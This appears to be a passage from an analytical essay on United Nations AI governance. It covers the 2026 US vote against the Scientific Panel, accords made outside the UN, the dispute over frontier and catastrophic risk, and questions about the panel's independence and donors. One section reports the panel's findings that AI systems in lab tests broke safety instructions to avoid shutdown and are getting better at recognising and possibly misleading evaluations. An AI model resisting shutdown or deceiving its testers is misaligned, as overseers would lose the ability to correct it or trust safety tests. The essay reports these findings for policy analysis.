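The members were uneasy about this conclusion. They warned that, given the speed of AI, a response might come too late if it waited for a threat to emerge. They suggested that governments might reconsider if AI systems that nobody could control became a real prospect, or if developers released systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state.

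The Advisory Body also looked for ways to secure compliance without a new treaty or a powerful inspectorate. The Financial Action Task Force relies on countries reviewing one another's controls on money laundering, and when countries fall short, their reputations suffer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards that governments enforce by restricting access to their markets.

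The Financial Action Task Force and ICAO support the UN's case less than they appear to. The G7 founded the task force, whose success therefore supports Kerry's view that a small group can set rules that others later accept. ICAO's standards have force because governments are willing to act on them. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to bar unsafe models from a large market, but even the European Union has postponed the high-risk obligations in its AI Act by 16 months.

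### The American vote

Enforcement at the UN would need the support of the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Scientific Panel's members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

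The 117 votes in favour were an overwhelming majority of those cast, but 72 of the 193 member states recorded no vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing his links to a state-owned bank. Close American allies, including Canada, Australia, Israel and South Korea, also backed the European Union's statement welcoming the panel, so the United States was isolated.

The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that she said would decide economic and strategic competition. This misdescribes the panel, whose role is "scientific rather than regulatory" (UN News, 2026), but the objection makes more sense as a warning about what the new bodies might become. A government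 that opposes even an advisory panel is very unlikely to accept inspectors.

### Agreements outside the UN in 2026

The most important governments and companies have meanwhile made arrangements outside the UN. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. After a summit that September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios.

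China has been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. The UN took nearly three times as long to get from its Advisory Body to its first Dialogue, but it was trying to include everyone. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, specialists noted that China's organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and they thought it offered more in appearances than in clear commitments.

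The White House accord is voluntary, and the American and Chinese governments have published few details of what they agreed, so neither arrangement shows that others have solved enforcement. But both reach the people who make the important decisions. The accord sets a deadline for companies that build advanced AI to hire auditors, whereas the Dialogue's co-chairs could offer only a non-binding summary. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing resembles something the Advisory Body wanted from the Dialogue but the General Assembly left out.

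Other countries have no say in either arrangement. Elizabeth Cousens, head of the United Nations Foundation, said in September that demand for international coordination on AI was growing, according to GZERO Media's *Is the world moving toward a global agreement on AI governance?* (2026). Her organisation exists to support the UN, so her optimism is unsurprising. The White House accord showed within days that demand for coordination need not mean demand for the UN to provide it.

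Cooperation outside the UN could still help it. In July, the specialists doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much that autumn unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific matters, such as incidents involving openly available models. One of them thought the UN could best serve by coordinating existing institutions without writing new frameworks. But the two most important countries, the United States and China, have so far preferred to work on their own.

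### What evidence and standards can do without force

Defenders of the UN reply that its work has value even if nobody has to obey it. When the Scientific Panel published its report, Guterres said the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand". Gill said the report had documented AI's unequal effects in a way that was "impossible to set aside". Gill's claim goes too far, because no government has to act on the report or even respond to it.

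Gill made a better argument in 2024, when he told TIME that companies and officials could leave a discussion with a shared sense that something was a problem. He said companies might not want to say so publicly, for fear of inviting regulation, but might quietly change what they did. This is plausible but hard to test, because quiet changes leave little evidence that the UN was the reason for them. Gill also acknowledged that if commitments are only voluntary, "the accountability gap increases".

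Shared evidence is most useful to governments that cannot produce their own. The panel reports that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Such a government could use the panel's work when it buys AI systems or writes a law, and its own courts and regulators would handle enforcement. Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy secretary-general, told the Geneva summit that binding global rules were not achievable in the present climate, which left national rules and company policies that take effect across borders as the alternatives.

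The comparison with climate change that the Advisory Body uses to support this argument also shows the argument's limits. The IPCC's assessments inform negotiations under a UN climate treaty, whereas the AI panel's go to a Dialogue that has no treaty to negotiate. Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, thought it would be difficult to get a treaty before the Dialogue meets again in May 2027.

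Technical standards may gain force sooner. Stokel-Walker describes an ITU standard, adopted in March 2025, for testing the large models on which many AI products are built. The standard is voluntary, but following international standards can help a company enter markets and get finance, according to Philippe Metzger, head of the International Electrotechnical Commission, another standards body. A state-backed Chinese academy is leading efforts to turn the ITU standard into a testing system. Countries that came to the Dialogue for a say in AI governance will therefore also need engineers in ITU's working groups, where China is already well prepared.

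## The dispute over frontier and catastrophic risk

Some critics say the UN has neglected the gravest dangers of AI, and others say it now gives them too much weight. The dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm from misuse of AI or loss of control over it. The charge of neglect fits the Advisory Body's 2024 report better than the Scientific Panel's preliminary report of July 2026, which the second group criticises.

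### The gravest risks in the Advisory Body's report

Near the start of its final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI listed the risks that concerned it: bias, surveillance, falsehoods invented by language models, disinformation, threats to peace and security, AI's energy consumption, autonomous weapons and upheaval in employment. The list does not include loss of control, but the body came close to the subject soon afterwards, when it wrote that nobody understood AI well enough "to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution". It used this point to argue that decision-makers should be accountable for systems they do not understand.

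Their suggestion that governments might reconsider an international agency if uncontrollable AI became a real prospect also shows that they took the danger seriously, but this concern had less effect on the institutions they designed. They wanted the scientific panel's annual report to cover both risks and opportunities, but they reserved its quarterly digests for ways AI could serve the UN's development goals and left new risks to occasional reports. They also wanted one of the dialogue's two yearly meetings to concentrate on risks, but the General Assembly settled on a single meeting, which left no separate session for them.

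Anyone who worries mainly about catastrophe can fairly object to these priorities. But the members described their report as a "majority consensus", so readers cannot tell from it how many members wanted more attention to catastrophic risk.

### What the Scientific Panel found

Less than two years later, the panel gave the subject a prominent place in its preliminary report, which the United Nations published on 1 July. The first of the report's eight main findings was that AI capabilities were advancing faster than anyone could measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. These figures ran only to May, which Maria Ressa said at the launch "already feels like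 a while ago", according to a United Nations transcript.

High scores do not make a model dangerous, and the panel noted that some models may have memorised the answers. Its findings on deception bear more directly on safety. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models were also getting better at recognising when they were being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Companies rely on such tests when deciding whether to release a model, and a model that can recognise a test and mislead its testers might hide a dangerous ability, either of its own accord or because a person told it to.

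The panel gave no figures for how often models deceive people or resist shutdown. Researchers often design laboratory tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results are better evidence of what a model can do than of what it usually does.

The panel was more worried about AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, than about chatbots. It found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that agents would follow their instructions. It also cited reports that AI developers use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code. Yoshua Bengio explained at the launch that this trend alarms many researchers because, if AI becomes as good at AI research as the best humans, each version could design a better successor and progress could speed up sharply. He said some people in the companies thought this might be only 18 months to two years away,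 but he was agnostic himself. Other researchers believed that progress had already reached a plateau, but he saw no evidence of that.

The panel's most detailed example of a dangerous ability came from computer security. In a few weeks of testing, advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, found many unknown flaws in widely used software. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026 with the help of such models. Defenders found these flaws, but an attacker with the same model could have found them too, so developers restricted access.

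The evidence on biological weapons was more limited. The panel reported that AI was gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but could not say how large the risk was. Because the General Assembly excluded military AI from the panel's mandate, the panel decided that it could not study chemical and biological misuse where this concerned the military. It can therefore examine whether AI would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether AI would help an army do so. The charge of neglect still holds here, although the member states, not the panel, are responsible for the exclusion.

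In a United Nations press release (2026), Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Neither he nor the panel estimated the probability of such harm, and scientists cannot give an absolute guarantee for most technologies. His statement matters because the panel also found that the tests that might reassure people are unreliable and largely designed by the companies being tested.

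### Why the co-chairs made no recommendations

At the launch, Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to analyse new models before their release. The US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models in June and had allowed them back only the night before the launch.

Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. He said that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth, as had happened to some extent in the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. People who had seen that process had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. Ressa argued, more practically, that a report without prescriptions would be usable in "Washington and Beijing and Manila". Governments would do the prescribing in Geneva the following week.

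They did not do so, since the Dialogue ended with a non-binding summary. Ressa had conceded that the panel's restraint might "sound like a cop-out". A reporter from the news agency AFP pressed her and Bengio on it, saying that the IPCC had also begun by explaining the science and that this had not worked. Bengio answered that scientists could still take part in policy debates outside the panel, as he and Ressa did.

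In practice, the panel did give some advice. It wrote that companies needed legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that the most urgent change in governance was to regulate how systems are designed instead of policing individual pieces of content. It called a UN platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists, and thought the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund might help poorer countries. It was more reserved about dangerous models. It contrasted the lack of independent testing in AI with the rules for medicines and aircraft, but did not propose that anyone do such testing.

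This makes the co-chairs' explanation less convincing. The panel called a UN forum promising, so it could presumably also have set out the advantages and drawbacks of an international testing body without telling governments to create one.

### The complaint that frontier risk comes first

Virginia Dignum and her colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden made the opposite criticism of the panel. Tucker and colleagues asked why it had put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of inequality and the harms existing systems cause. They pointed out that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they did not question those members' integrity. They wanted the panel to explain how it had chosen and ranked its topics.

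The panel published no such explanation, so the complaint about method is sound. The claim that the panel treated other harms in much less depth is harder to accept. Five of the eight main findings concern neglected languages, countries' capacity to influence AI, the conditions in which AI is useful, disinformation and human rights. The panel's executive summary describes AI-generated images of child abuse and deaths linked to chatbots before it mentions catastrophe.

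Tucker and colleagues also accused the panel of inconsistency for warning against letting developers assess their own systems while drawing heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. The criticism is fair for computer security, where the panel relied on Anthropic's own accounts of Mythos. It is less fair for the finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months, which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models but does not build them.

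Some of the panel's sources have other weaknesses. The panel cited a theoretical paper from 2015 for its statement that methods of controlling highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped, but that paper is older than every system the panel was describing. The panel also cited the International AI Safety Report, of which Bengio is the lead author, at least seven times. Citing that report is reasonable because it is a broad review of research, but it means that governments hoping for a second opinion from the UN received one based partly on the same report.

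Another criticism, from Tucker and colleagues, is that the panel smoothed over its members' disagreements, although the General Assembly had asked it to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree. The panel said only that its members broadly agreed and that none was expected to endorse every point. The Advisory Body had used almost the same words when Dignum was a member. That wording suited the Advisory Body better, because its job was to agree on recommendations, not to document a scientific debate.

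Ressa defended the search for agreement. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists from different backgrounds had settled on the minimum they all accepted. That is hard to reconcile with the panel's disclaimer that members did not have to endorse every point. Some members may reject some of the report's claims, and readers cannot tell which.

The panel reported that forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differed by a factor of ten and explained some of the assumptions behind them. It gave no similar range of expert opinion on loss of control, though governments need one there at least as much.

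Tucker and colleagues also warn that by presenting existing rules as unfit for frontier models, the panel could push states towards "reckless, discretionary interventions" such as the American order against Anthropic. That order came before the report, so it is not evidence that the panel has had this effect. They would have preferred the panel to build on laws already in operation, including the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. The panel would presumably answer that it found little evidence of how well any such instruments work. It plans a brief on the question.

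Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" leaves out the people who design and train them. A government that adopted such a definition might find it harder to hold a company responsible for what its system did. Salvaggio credits the panel with one sensible passage that traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. Bengio likewise said at the launch that AI was not "some God-given thing" and that people could choose to develop it differently. The panel's members evidently do not think that machines alone are responsible, but they could have made this clear in the definition.

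### Safety and the priorities of poorer countries

In the UN's consultation before the Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Those other groups may not have been thinking of catastrophe, since "safety" can also mean protecting children from chatbots or patients from a wrong diagnosis. But a panel that concentrated on loss of control would have focused on an issue that most governments had not ranked first. Indian and civil society groups also asked the Dialogue to look beyond frontier risks.

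The two priorities overlap more than the ranking suggests. The panel found that poorer countries are especially exposed to the misuse of AI because they are less able to cope with an attack. It also found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A national institute that tests models in local languages would be both a safety measure and a form of capacity-building. The panel mentions such institutes as one way to help countries govern AI.

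Bengio also linked the future of frontier AI to inequality. He said that if progress levels off soon, other countries will catch up fairly quickly and the concentration of power will be less of a problem. If progress continues at an exponential rate, the gap will probably grow, and economic and military power could become "a tool of domination". So even a government that cares only about its country's share of the benefits needs to know how fast the most advanced models are improving. That is a good reason for the panel to cover them, but the panel should still explain how it ranked its topics.

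### Rules of procedure and members from industry

The panel's answers to its critics depend on people trusting its independence. Oweke says the AI panel lacks ready-made rules of procedure, unlike the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES. In those bodies, an assembly of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, how reports are prepared and the role of experts, and a smaller bureau applies them. At the AI panel, the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to do both jobs.

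This arrangement spares the panel the line-by-line government approval required for the IPCC's summaries. Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether states could filter the AI panel's work in a similar way. The panel states in its report that it had full discretion over the contents, but without published rules, outsiders must rely on the panel's own account of how it reaches conclusions. Ressa said the members wrote the report in only about a month and a half.

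Governments agreed much more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. But according to Oweke, four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, some of which are accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. These four cannot outvote the other 36, but they could still have considerable influence on a technical question that few of the others understand. However, a panel with nobody from industry would know less about how companies build frontier models.

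The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a way to draw on companies' knowledge while limiting their influence. Large and small companies would sit on an industry advisory council, and civil society would have a separate council. Each working group could include up to three specialists with ties to industry. This arrangement would let outsiders see where companies had given advice.

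The General Assembly instead let the panel consult outside experts informally, which is quicker but leaves less of a record. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, reports that several members of its community contributed to the panel's report. This was not improper, and a report written so quickly needed help, but a formal council would have made it easier to see whether other institutes and regions had the same opportunity.

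### Donors and declarations of interest

The panel named its donors but did not publish the amounts, the split between cash and in-kind help, or any conditions. Tucker and colleagues do not regard this as evidence that donors captured the panel, but they find it awkward that a body warning about the concentration of AI in rich countries and companies depends on three rich governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth came from technology. Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, disclosed beneath it that it had also received money from the Omidyar Network.

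Two members of staff in Gill's office handle fundraising and logistics for the panel. Three people from the UN University help to draft and edit the panel's texts, and on matters of substance they answer to the panel, not to Gill's office. This arrangement partly protects the panel's scientific work and goes some way towards the firewall that Tucker and colleagues want, though they do not mention it. But an office with its own policies to promote still handles the fundraising.

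A more serious allegation followed in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), in the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". No other outlet appears to have confirmed the story, and a tie to a donor does not show that the donor changed a finding. But the panel has made the allegation hard to assess by leaving individual declarations out of its report, even though its members must disclose their conflicts of interest.

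Bengio's many positions show why such declarations would be useful. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines Bengio's roles in Britain, where he chaired the government-commissioned International AI Safety Report. In April 2025, the government gave notice of a non-competitive £720,000 contract for Mila. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a programme that funds a project he leads. Kahl argues that each role may be properly managed while nobody checks how they fit together. None of these positions is at the UN, and they do not show that Bengio influenced the panel improperly, but a list would let readers of the panel's report weigh such overlaps for themselves.

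Other scientific bodies handle declarations of interest in different ways. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual declarations, and that the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its members' declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The AI panel could follow the IPCC, though Tucker and colleagues prefer full publication because so few companies control the technology. They also want a conflict-of-interest committee with rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion, and pooled funding so that no donor can pay for a particular piece of work. In their view, these changes are up to the member states and the UN Secretariat, so Gill is in a position to influence this part of the dispute over catastrophic risk.
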